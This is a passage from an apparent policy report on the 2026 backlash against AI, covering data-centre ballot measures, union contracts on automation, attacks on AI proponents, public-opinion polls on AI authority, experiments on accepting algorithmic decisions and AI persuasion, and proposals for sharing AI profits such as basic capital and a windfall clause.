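A year later, communities in ten states voted directly on data centres. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* gives an early count of 41 local measures. *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues, cites a later count by the advocacy group More Perfect Union, which found that 44 of 47 had passed. Ohio alone approved 21. The industry's only clear win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

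The ballot measures on data centres ranged from advisory votes to bans. One in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

About 77% of the votes on these measures favoured restrictions. However, only 265,967 votes were cast, compared with more than 100 million in the 2022 midterm elections, and places where residents had fought to get a measure onto the ballot were probably more hostile to data centres than average. Still, 76% of voters in an NBC exit poll said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, which suggests that the result was fairly typical.

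It is less clear how far data centres decided the larger contests. Democrats who wanted a moratorium won the governorships of Texas and Georgia for the first time in decades. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that in Ohio, Sherrod Brown took a Senate seat from the Republican Jon Husted by 50% to 45.1% after calling him "the face of data centers" in an advertisement. But Democrats did well across the country. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, note that voters worried more about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy. They also report that 23% told NBC that AI and data centres had been crucial to their vote for Congress, and 33% called them a major factor.

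Abbott's defeat is especially hard to interpret because he had paused data centres himself. Voters who cared about the issue may have distrusted his late change of position, or they may have voted him out for other reasons. A study modelled on Aidt and Franck's work on the Swing riots would compare places near planned data centres with places far from any. The Daily Yonder, a news site about rural America, found mixed effects in rural counties, according to a summary published alongside McLaren's article.

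Politicians may react even if data centres changed few votes. In an August memo, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee warned AI companies that if Husted lost and data centres were blamed, politicians everywhere would avoid the next project (Wilkins 2026, *Leaked Memo Shows Republicans Are Terrified of the Backlash*).

The results also suggest that political spending by AI companies, which Carvalho fears, has limited power. Elon Musk, whose companies build data centres and AI models, spent $474 million on the midterms, a record for one donor, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). More Perfect Union puts his spending in Texas at $224 million, and both of his preferred candidates there lost. Money might work better on issues that are less visible to voters than data centres.

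### Union contracts

The dockworkers who closed American ports in October 2024 ratified their new contract in February 2025. It runs until September 2030 and keeps a ban on fully automated terminals. Ports may introduce some partly automated equipment, but only with guarantees for the dockworkers' jobs.

Video game performers began a strike over AI in July 2024 that lasted almost eleven months. Under the contract they approved in July 2025, a company needs a performer's informed consent before it makes a digital replica of the performer's voice or movements. Performers can also suspend that consent during a strike, so a studio can't use replicas of striking performers to produce new dialogue.

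Both contracts support the earlier point that workers can bargain over automation while employers still need them. The consent clause also lets performers withhold their replicas, in addition to their work. But only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union, and a contract with one employer cannot stop a rival from using machines. A studio could also avoid the clause by using a voice that resembled nobody in particular.

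### Attacks on people and buildings

In early April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Gibson was unhurt. Police described the shooting as isolated, according to Semafor's *Data-center proponents targeted by shooter* (2026), which mentions no arrest.

Later that month there were two attacks at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In the first, a 20-year-old man carrying an anti-AI manifesto allegedly threw a firebomb at the house, and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. Two days later police arrested a man and a woman in their twenties for allegedly firing a gun outside. The Week's *The backlash turns violent* (2026) describes both cases as they stood in April, when neither had gone to trial.

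In September about ten people smashed windows and painted slogans at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and vandals damaged an AI company's building nearby. Wilkins (2026) is titled *Protestors Ransack AI Lab, Leave Graffiti*, but police mentioned only the broken windows and graffiti in their statement. They questioned a 25-year-old woman and released her without conditions.

These attacks were serious, but they do not amount to an uprising. The Swing rioters broke hundreds of machines with the support of many of their neighbours, whereas a handful of people carried out the 2026 attacks, mostly alone or in small groups. Two of the four targets were private homes. The violence may raise AI companies' security spending, but there is no sign that it won any concessions. Peaceful opponents, meanwhile, were stopping projects every week.

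### What the opponents object to

People who oppose a particular data centre mostly talk about its effects on the neighbourhood. Data Center Watch's reports repeatedly cite electricity bills, water, noise, property values and the loss of green space. Republican officials tend to complain about tax breaks and Democratic officials about the environment, and both worry about the grid. Jamil Davis, who canvassed voters in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Capital B that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time. He also sees an old pattern of companies putting polluting buildings in Black neighbourhoods.

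These complaints differ from those of the two drivers at Tern. Someone who lives beside a noisy data centre may not mind who receives the profits or whether a machine gives the orders. If the owner paid for the power lines, recycled the water and quietened the fans, that neighbour might be content, even if the computers later replaced half the country's office workers.

Some opponents of data centres do have larger aims. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent both voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI and the corruption of "Big Tech oligarchs". The writer and activist Astra Taylor has called data centres a place where communities can resist a "billionaire agenda". Tony McDonald, the developer in Jay, also thinks that part of the hostility to his project is fear of AI, though he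 has an interest in blaming something other than the project itself.

A retired engineer who worries about her water and a translator who has lost his clients to AI may both vote against a data centre, and the result doesn't distinguish between their motives. Having the support of both groups helps the movement win votes, but the movement could split once companies offer to deal with the local problems.

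### Who organises the opposition

Supporters describe the opposition as a spontaneous revolt that crosses party lines, and good evidence supports this. Citizens, rather than elected officials, started more than half of the ballot measures of November 2026. Of the politicians who had publicly opposed large projects in their districts by early 2025, 55% were Republicans and 45% were Democrats. In July 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives voted 52 to 0 for a bill to make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades.

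The magazine City Journal gives a different account, in which left-wing activists use data centres to recruit ordinary Americans. It points to the Democratic Socialists of America, who campaign for moratoria in several states, and to Honor the Earth, an activist group that trains opponents and maps proposed sites. Commentators on the energy industry have accused national environmental funders of paying for groups that look local, and a developer in Utah claimed that his opponents had arrived by bus, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

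Organised groups clearly help the opposition. By early 2025 a coalition in Northern Virginia already had 41 member organisations, some with staff who could lobby and file lawsuits. But these groups do not explain why so many people agreed with them. City Journal itself says that local environmental and preservation groups led the early opposition in Virginia, and Taylor describes the issue as a political opportunity, which suggests that activists were joining something already under way. Outsiders can be bused in to a public meeting, but only residents could vote in Joliet, Illinois, where nearly 80% chose to restrict data centres.

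The industry also had organisers. Data Center Resistance, an opposition group, claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group has a reason to exaggerate, but even a much smaller spending advantage for the industry would make it hard to attribute the result to paid activists.

Some also suspect that foreign governments amplify the opposition. City Journal notes that Taylor advises an international left-wing organisation and that a Filipino group opposes American plans for the AI supply chain. Neither fact shows that a foreign state paid for or directed any campaign in the United States. Foreign accounts could still spread angry posts about data centres. To show that these posts mattered, an investigator would have to trace the accounts and find that the posts had reached people who were not already opposed. Local problems, such as higher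 bills, would anger people even without foreign influence.

### Whether building stopped, moved or became dearer

The boom in data centre construction has continued, although opponents have stopped individual projects. The best evidence comes from satellite images, which show when builders start on the foundations and steel. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) calculates from these images that developers began 8.4 gigawatts of data centres between July and September 2026, 28% less than in the previous quarter but 55% more than a year earlier. They began another 4.6 gigawatts in October, the second-highest monthly total on record.

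A few huge buildings can shift a quarter's figures. Three of them made up over a third of October's total, and if they had started a month sooner, the third-quarter fall would have been 14%. One was in Abilene, Texas, where work began while both of the state's pauses were in force. Pauses on new permits and connections have little effect on projects that already have them. Nationwide, 58 gigawatts are now under construction, nearly as much as the 65 gigawatts already running.

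Some of the delays are unrelated to opposition. In February the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30% to 50% of the data centres due to open in 2026 would be late, and it blamed shortages of power and grid equipment as well as local opposition (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*).

There is less evidence on whether projects move elsewhere. Tract's new proposal in Arizona shows that a developer can propose another site nearby, and analysts expect others to switch states. Switching states will become harder if the winners of the November elections keep their promises. Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause, and those states hold 41% of the country's planned capacity.

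The price of local consent has risen in some places. Amazon paid $427 million for a former university campus in Loudoun County, Virginia, about four times its assessed value, because it expected to build data centres there. In October 2026, after residents objected, it agreed never to build them there. It also gave the county 25 acres worth about $65 million and $5 million for housing, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026). Existing data centres already fund about 39% of Loudoun's budget, so the county could afford to refuse more, but a poorer county might have accepted them.

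*Motståndet mot datacenter växer*, published by the Swedish outlet Dagens PS, reports that American banks now look more closely at local support and permits before they finance a data centre. Heatmap found that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled. If a developer spends $20 million preparing each proposal and half of them fail, it spends $40 million for every approval. The extra $20 million adds 1% to the cost of a $2 billion data centre. If preparation costs $200 million per proposal, the failures add 10%. Large technology companies could pay either amount, but a small developer might not survive two refusals in a row.

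Pauses in data-centre construction could make some AI owners richer. In the main North American markets, only 1.4% of data-centre capacity was vacant in the first half of 2026, and customers had already leased 80% of what was under construction, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*. If pauses keep new competitors out while demand grows, companies that already own data centres can charge more for them. The pauses would spare residents the noise but could make ownership of AI more concentrated.

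## Whether people accept economic decisions made by machines

People can approve of AI, use it, obey it or consent to its authority, and they often do one of these without the others. For example, a resident who votes against a data centre may well have asked a chatbot to help with her letter of objection.

A driver at Tern gets her route from an AI system every morning. She approves of the system if she thinks it does more good than harm. She uses AI if she chooses to ask a chatbot about her tax return. She obeys the system when she drives the route it set, perhaps only because she needs the job. She consents to its authority if she accepts that it should set the routes, understands roughly what that means for her, and could say no without losing her livelihood. Tern can easily count the drivers who follow their routes, but it would learn very little about consent from the count.

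### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March survey of 1,397 American adults. Gen Z here means people born from 1997 to 2008.

| | All adults | Gen Z |
|---|---|---|
| Have used AI to research a topic | 51% | 63% |
| Trust AI's information most or almost all of the time | 21% | 26% |
| Would be willing to have an AI supervisor | 15% | 18% |
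| Think AI will reduce the number of jobs | 70% | 81% |
| Think the people leading AI development represent their interests | 5% | 8% |

On the question about supervisors, 80% of adults were unwilling to have a job in which their "direct supervisor was an AI program" that assigned their tasks and set their schedule. In households with incomes below $50,000, 20% were willing, compared with 11% to 13% in richer households. Poorer people may be less able to turn a job down, in which case their answers are better evidence that they would obey an AI supervisor than that they consent to having one.

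Of the respondents, 47% said that the leaders of AI development did not represent their interests, and 46% did not know enough to say. Among those who said they knew a great deal about AI, 64% felt unrepresented. Learning more about AI might therefore make people less willing to accept the owners' authority, although people who already distrusted the owners may have read more about them.

Many young Americans also use AI regularly, but their feelings about it have worsened. In Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), 51% of people aged 14 to 29 used AI at least weekly, about the same as a year earlier. Over that year, the share who said AI made them angry rose from 22% to 31%, and the share who said it excited them fell from 36% to 22%. Among those with jobs, 48% thought the risks of AI at work outweighed the benefits, and 15% thought the opposite.

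Only 18% of daily AI users were angry about AI, compared with 59% of people who never used it. Using AI may make people like it, or people who like it may use it more. But excitement among daily users fell by 18 points in a year, so regular use does not seem to be making young people like AI more.

People can also want AI's help more than their use of it suggests. In an experiment described in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers sorted items into categories and could follow an AI system's recommendations. They relied on the recommendations 30.5% of the time when nobody was watching. When a human resources specialist could see their choices, they relied on them about a seventh less, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points. They seem to have ignored useful advice because they worried about how following it would look.

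### How the question changes the answer

Forecasts of which jobs AI threatens differ widely, and *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) suggests that this may be why public opinion is unsettled. According to this preprint, many people fear that AI will take their jobs, but a majority seems optimistic about its overall impact. Answers also vary by age group and by how a survey frames its questions.

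The Quinnipiac results are gloomier, but they vary in the same way. 55% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. The figures were 64% and 27% for education, but almost equal for health care, at 45% and 43%. Although 70% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, only 30% of employed people were concerned about their own jobs.

Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. Quinnipiac asked people to imagine an AI tool proven to be more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% wanted to rely on the tool alone, 14% on a human alone, and 81% on both. The question about supervisors had no such middle option. Many of the 80% who refused an AI supervisor might accept one if they could appeal to a human manager.

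People are similarly reluctant to let AI make hiring decisions on its own. In a YouGov poll, 55% of Americans said they definitely would not let AI "decide whether they are hired for a job they applied for" without human review. They were less opposed to AI acting on their behalf, and 28% would definitely or probably let it negotiate the price of a major purchase. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* describes an earlier survey in which people chose an algorithm over a human 52.2% of the time. Their choices depended heavily on cost, speed and accuracy, which a general question about trust does not measure.

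None of these questions is about whether AI should set taxes, wages or benefits, and the 2026 polls covered only Americans. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* comes closer to economic policy. It surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who they think will win and lose from AI, and a significant portion regarded AI as a threat. The paper argues that politicians' ability to exploit the issue will depend on such beliefs, but people's beliefs about who will lose from AI don't show who they think should make economic decisions.

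### Choosing who divides the money

In an online experiment reported in *Ruled by Robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) let 212 participants choose whether a human or an algorithm would divide their earnings. Nearly all were students from the University of Hamburg's pool of volunteers. Participants first earned tokens from a coin toss, counting zeros and an intelligence puzzle, which represented luck, effort and talent respectively.

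Chugunova and Luhan then put the participants into pairs and asked each person to choose a human or an algorithm as the decision-maker. The human was a stranger who received a flat fee and instructions to be fair. The algorithm copied the judgements of 506 people in an earlier survey. If 76% of them had left earnings from effort unchanged in a given situation, the algorithm did the same with a probability of 76%.

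Participants chose the algorithm over a human stranger about 64% of the time. Chugunova and Luhan had expected participants to prefer the algorithm if the human might be biased, so in some sessions they told the stranger which of two paintings each participant preferred. Even a fact this trivial can create favouritism, but it didn't change how often participants chose the algorithm. People who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were more likely to choose the human.

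Despite their preference for the algorithm, participants were slightly happier with human decisions. They particularly disliked decisions that followed no consistent principle, such as redistributing money someone had earned by counting zeros but letting the winner of a coin toss keep everything. About 13% of the algorithm's decisions were inconsistent, compared with 3% of human ones, because the algorithm treated each task separately. But participants still rated human decisions a little higher when Chugunova and Luhan adjusted for this.

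The result is good evidence that people do not always insist on a human judge, even on a question of fairness. It is weaker evidence that they like machines, because the alternative to the algorithm was one stranger, and many participants may have preferred the combined opinion of several hundred people.

### Voting on a rule that AI designed

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) let people vote on a rule for sharing money. Four players received coins in each of ten rounds, and one player usually received more than the other three. Each player decided how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them.

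Suppose the richer player has 10 coins and puts in 5, while each of the others has 4 and puts in all of them. The fund grows from 17 to 27.2, and three familiar rules would divide it as follows:

| Rule | Richer player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

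The third rule rewards the poorer players for giving everything they had, but the richer player gets back less than she put in. If she stops contributing, everyone has less to share. Equal shares have a different problem, because a player who contributes nothing still receives a quarter of the fund.

Koster and colleagues trained software to imitate how real people played and voted. They then had an AI system try out rules on these simulated players and rewarded it for winning their votes. The rule it found was closest to the third one, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins.

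In the main test, 2,508 people played under the AI's rule and one of the three others, then voted on which to use in a final game for more money. The AI's rule won 66.2% of votes against equal shares, 60.8% against the second rule and 54.5% against the third. It had no reliable lead over the third rule when players' starting coins were most unequal. Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the money themselves and paid them £2 for every vote they won. The AI's rule won 63.3% of the votes against them from a new group of 244 players.

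Voting for the AI's rule is much closer to consent than following an order is. The players had experienced both rules, and their votes affected their earnings. The AI's rule was simple enough to draw as a chart, so a voter could in principle have inspected it. However, the AI was popular because its designers had rewarded it for winning votes. An AI owner could instead reward a system for raising profits and never hold a vote.

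### A small power to adjust

People may accept a machine's decisions more readily if they can change them a little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict how 20 school students had done in a mathematics test. Participants could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

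Only 32% of participants chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. The share was 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could completely overrule half of the forecasts.

A second experiment, with 816 people, tested how much control people needed over the model's forecasts. When they couldn't adjust the forecasts, 47% chose the model. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, the shares were 71%, 71% and 68%. Those allowed to change a forecast by up to 2 percentiles changed it by only 1.33 on average.

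Being able to adjust the model's forecasts helped the participants, because more of them used the model and their forecasts improved. But an owner could offer workers similar control to get them to accept a system they had good reason to refuse. If Tern let its drivers swap two stops a day, they might stop objecting to a system that sets their hours and pay. This might not work, because Dietvorst and colleagues studied people making forecasts about others. Workers whose own wages are at stake may care a great deal whether they can change them by 2% or 10%.

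### Working for an AI manager

People dislike the idea of an AI manager, but they may respond to one much as they do to a human manager. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers with an AI manager and those with a human one did not differ significantly in performance, motivation, sense of fairness or willingness to continue. In a survey for the same study, people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI.

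Mechanical Turk workers are used to getting tasks from a website, so the switch may have mattered less to them than it would to a nurse or a builder. The review also describes five studies, some with a live manager based on the language model GPT-3, in which participants felt they had lower status and reported more negative emotions under an algorithm. People may therefore resent an algorithm even when they follow its instructions.

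Obedient workers may also put less care into their work. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) reports an online experiment in which some people were told that AI would judge their work and others that humans would. Those who expected an AI judge produced more, but their work was worse than that of people who produced the same amount for a human judge. They also used outside tools, including AI, more often, though this did not seem to explain the difference.

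*From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of AI in workplaces, found that people treated an AI manager's instructions as correct unless they had a reason to think otherwise. Managers saw workers who departed from the instructions as disrupting everyone else's work. Once AI assigned the tasks, workers had fewer conversations in which they could ask a human manager for an exception or an explanation. They might therefore comply more under AI partly because they have fewer chances to argue.

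The largest test was in hiring. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports a field experiment in which Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 53,660 of the 70,884 job applications a firm received to an interview with either AI or a human. The AI interviews led to more job offers, and more people started work and stayed through the first weeks or months. Human recruiters still evaluated the candidates and decided whom to hire, so this result does not contradict the YouGov poll. The review also cites two studies in which rejected applicants thought better of an organisation if a human manager had reviewed the AI's decision.

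Participants in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) proposed similar conditions for AI agents that stand in for a manager. They wanted explicit agreements on where a company could use the agents. They also wanted a protected right to ask for a human instead, which would make obedience more like consent if workers could use it without harming their careers.

### When the choice is permanent

The experiments involved small sums and short commitments. Chugunova and Luhan's participants earned €8.72 on average in 45 minutes, and Koster and colleagues' players could vote out a rule after ten rounds. A person could reasonably accept a machine's decisions under these conditions but refuse to be bound by them for life.

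Suppose an AI system would set a worker's pay for the next 30 years, with an 80% chance of leaving her £1,000 a year better off and a 20% chance of leaving her £5,000 a year worse off. On average, she would lose £200 a year. If she can leave after the first year, she should still try it, because she would leave only if it went badly, and her average gain over the 30 years would be £23,000. If she can never leave, she would lose an average of £6,000 over the same period.

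Nobody in these experiments profited from owning the algorithm, and the human decision-maker in Chugunova and Luhan's study had no stake in the result. If a few people owned the system that set everyone's pay, workers would have to ask both whether it was fair and whether its owners could profit by making it less fair. Only 5% of Americans think the leaders of AI development represent them, so many people might answer differently from the students in Hamburg.

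### Acceptance by drift

People might hand economic decisions to machines one at a time, each because it was convenient, and later find it too expensive to take them back. In that case, they would never have faced a clear choice about giving machines permanent control.

Suppose a country hands economic decisions to machines in 30 steps, and each step makes another 2% of output depend on them. Each step adds only 0.17% of a year's output to what the country would lose if the machines shut down for a month, and all 30 together add 5%. Each step may have been reasonable, but nobody was asked whether to accept the total risk.

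Some of the 2026 evidence fits this argument, since it suggests that people can start relying on AI without trusting it. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who used AI for research rose from 37% to 51%, while their trust in its information hardly changed.

Staying with a system is weak evidence of consent when leaving is too hard. The philosopher David Hume made this objection in 1748 to the idea that people consent to a government by remaining in the country. He compared such people to a man who wakes up on a ship at sea and can leave only by jumping overboard.

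The main reply is that people will notice what they are losing and refuse to continue. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that voters shut out of a booming economy would be furious and might stop the boom. Recent opinion gives this some support. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% in less than a year. According to Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), the oldest members of Gen Z are the angriest, and a Gallup researcher suggests that worse prospects for entry-level workers may be the reason. Voters in many places have also restricted data centres, even as people use AI more.

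Whether people refuse machine decisions in time depends partly on how visible their losses are. A worker knows when she has lost her job, but she may never find out that an AI system offered her 3% less than someone else, or rejected her application when a human recruiter would have interviewed her. People are therefore more likely to drift into accepting machine decisions where the losses are small and scattered.

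Whether voters would stop the machines also depends on how fast the economy comes to rely on them. If 2% of output depends on machines at first and that share rises by 6 percentage points a year, stopping them for a month would lose 1.7% of a year's output after three years and about 5.2% after ten. Angry voters could still accept the larger loss, but their government would have a much stronger argument for waiting.

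### Consent after persuasion by AI

AI could also change what people want. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 written conversations. In the first experiment, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI model or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

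The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than an unrelated conversation did, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

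AI also changed what people did. In another experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to the charity Save the Children.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write and how fast. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

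A person who changes her mind after hearing good arguments can still give real consent, whether the arguments came from a machine or an economist. Her consent is more doubtful if AI could have talked her into the opposite view just as easily, because her agreement would then depend mostly on who had paid for the conversation. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* argues that heavy investment in AI has given technology companies more reason to seek influence over their regulators, and they would have reason to influence voters too.

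Suppose 40% of voters support machine control of the economy and 60% oppose it. Supporters use AI to persuade voters and convert 48% of opponents, while opponents use human persuaders and convert 30% of supporters. Support rises to about 57%. If both sides use equally good AI, each converts 48% of the other's voters, and support reaches only 49.6%. So whether both sides have equal access to AI could decide the vote, even if every voter has heard both sides.

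The illustration probably exaggerates the effect, because participants gave their new ratings straight after a conversation and most voters would not spend a quarter of an hour debating policy with a chatbot. Voters might also be harder to persuade about AI's own authority than about other issues, since they could suspect the motives of whoever ran the chatbot. A speed limit on political chatbots might remove their advantage in each conversation, but a company could still run a million conversations at once, far more than any team of debaters could.

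## Whether a share of the returns would secure acceptance

AI owners could pay people to accept concentrated ownership instead of persuading them. A few owners would keep the machines, and everyone else would get an income or some assets. This might satisfy the driver at Tern who wants the staff to share the profits, but not his colleague who refuses to take orders from a machine.

Supporters of sharing the returns hope it would reduce unrest as well as poverty. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) expect people whose living standards do not fall to be less likely to demand drastic changes.

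### Cash, assets and votes

A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Universal basic capital gives everyone a share of income-producing assets, such as stock in AI companies. A tax on capital or computing raises money, but people get nothing from it until the government spends it. Under a Windfall Clause, an AI company promises in advance to donate part of its profits if they become enormous.

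| Policy | What people receive | Vote on how the machines are used |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Cash | No |
| Universal basic capital | Shares and the income from them | Only if the shares carry votes |
| Tax on capital or computing | Whatever the government pays for with it | No |
| Windfall Clause | Whatever the fund's managers pay for | No |

Voting rights matter even to people who only want the money. Suppose a public fund holds 20% of an AI company for the citizens and the founder holds 51%. The founder can reinvest all the profit and pay no dividend. Ordinary shareholders could sell some shares to raise cash, but Growiec and colleagues would forbid people to sell or accumulate basic capital, because inequality would otherwise return. If the fund could not sell its shares either, citizens would own a valuable asset that paid them nothing. The scheme therefore needs a minimum dividend,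 or enough votes to demand one.

### Which policies would still work after full automation

Growiec and colleagues use their production model to compare the main proposals. They expect owners of hardware to receive nearly all income once AI can do every essential task, so they favour policies that share out this income. Their first choices are universal basic capital and a basic income that rises with capital income and is funded by taxes on capital. The funding matters because a government that gave everyone £4,000 and charged everyone a £4,000 tax would leave everyone's income unchanged.

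Governments could also sell permits to build robots and computing hardware, and pay the proceeds to citizens. This would work much like a capital tax but be harder to evade, because companies would have to pay before they built anything.

Growiec and colleagues expect less from other taxes. Nobody can move land abroad to avoid a tax, but land and other natural resources earn less than 5% of income. A consumption tax reaches owners only when they spend, and would fail if machines used most of what the economy produced.

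Their last choice is a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. It would fall on the use of software, whose share of income they expect to shrink towards zero. In the earlier illustration, software's share ends up at 3% if hardware is scarce but about 45% if hardware keeps pace, so a 20% tax on software income would raise 0.6% or 9% of national income, respectively. The same tax on physical capital would raise 19% or 10%, so it is the safer choice.

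Universal basic capital and a basic income funded by a capital tax could give people the same income, but the tax would leave the capital with a few owners. They could move it abroad, understate its value or lobby for the basic income to grow more slowly than their profits. Growiec and colleagues suggest that universal basic capital would avoid some of these problems, though they call this speculative. Owners would have similar reasons to resist handing over the shares. In one scheme, large firms would give stock to a public fund in proportion to their domestic sales, so they could not avoid contributing by moving their headquarters abroad.

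Taxes on company profits have a similar weakness. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites research by Faivre and Cen, who would rather tax a company's activity or its unusually high returns, because companies can easily shift their profits abroad.

The public does not need to take all the gains from AI. In the model of *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025), raising the public's share from a low level to 33% helps about as much as a large improvement in AI. Going from there to full nationalisation adds less, especially if AI is expensive to deploy safely. According to the paper, more competition among AI companies could also shrink the profits available to share.

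Workers could also compensate one another. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) presents a model in which AI raises some workers' wages and lowers others', and transfers from the workers who gain to those who lose leave everybody better off. That could work while AI complements many workers. With transformative AI, few workers would gain, so the money would have to come from owners.

### A fixed payment while the economy grows

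A payment fixed in money can look generous when it starts and become trivial later. Suppose average income is £40,000 per person, 40% of it comes from capital, and the government pays everyone £4,000 a year. That is a quarter of capital income. The economy then doubles three times at constant prices, and capital's share rises to 90%. The percentages in brackets are shares of average income:

| | Average income | Capital's share | Fixed payment | Payment of a quarter of capital income |
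|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | £40,000 | 40% | £4,000 (10%) | £4,000 (10%) |
| After one doubling | £80,000 | 60% | £4,000 (5%) | £12,000 (15%) |
| After two | £160,000 | 75% | £4,000 (2.5%) | £30,000 (19%) |
| After three | £320,000 | 90% | £4,000 (1.3%) | £72,000 (22.5%) |

Someone with no other income can still buy as much with the fixed £4,000 as before, but she has fallen far behind everyone else and may no longer be able to afford land or housing. The owners gain £68,000 a year per recipient if the payment stays fixed, so they have good reason to lobby against linking it to their profits.

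A payment linked to capital income is less secure from year to year. If that income halved in a financial crisis, so would the payment, unless the government had saved during better years.

### The Windfall Clause of 2019

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted AI companies to promise a share of any huge profits before anyone knew which company would succeed. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

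In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes $24 billion on the second band and $464 billion on the third, or $488 billion in total. Shared among ten billion people, that would be about $49 each per year.

The promise is cheap as long as such profits are unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues calculate that the promise would have cost a company with a 1% chance of success about $650 million in 2019. At the 10% discount rate they give, it would have cost roughly $1 billion, which a large company could still afford. They also think American law would allow the promise, because courts judge a company's gifts by their expected cost when the company promised them.

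Companies would owe nothing under the clause if competition kept their profits low. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045, each AI company's profit is about 0.015% of world output, well below the level at which payments begin, even though AI might already have displaced many workers.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes might be better overall, but argue that a few companies are easier to convince than a political majority, and that the clause could send money abroad, which most taxes do not. They also admit that a company might find loopholes or break its promise.

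### Whether people who fear AI want transfers

Transfers can secure acceptance only if the people whom AI threatens want them. In 2019 the political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experiments for the paper *No Rage Against the Machines*. Telling people about automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it, according to Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019). Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people remained just as opposed to immigration and trade after seeing evidence that automation was a greater risk to jobs than either.

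Other researchers found an effect when they made the threat more personal. Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, asked 4,284 American workers how likely they were to lose their jobs to automation within ten years. The average answer was 35%. They then told half of the workers the average estimate for their occupation. Some had expected a higher figure and others a lower one. Workers who learned that their risk was 50 to 100 percentage points higher than they had thought wanted an income tax rate 4 percentage points higher and a basic income more than twice as large. They were also more likely to say they would join a union, but no more likely to say they would retrain.

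Several studies suggest that worried workers would rather restrict the technology than be paid to accept it. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) found that workers who worried about technology wanted to slow it down but showed little extra demand for compensation. In an experiment by Anelli and colleagues, workers who watched videos of AI doing the main task of their occupation became more supportive of an automation tax and AI regulation, but not of ordinary redistribution.

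*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, surveyed in late 2024. In the group that read no political statement, 64% wanted politicians to act on automation and AI. Reading a pessimistic statement raised demand for action by 6.7 percentage points. But support for redistribution rose slightly even among people who read an optimistic statement, so just thinking about the subject may have been enough to raise it.

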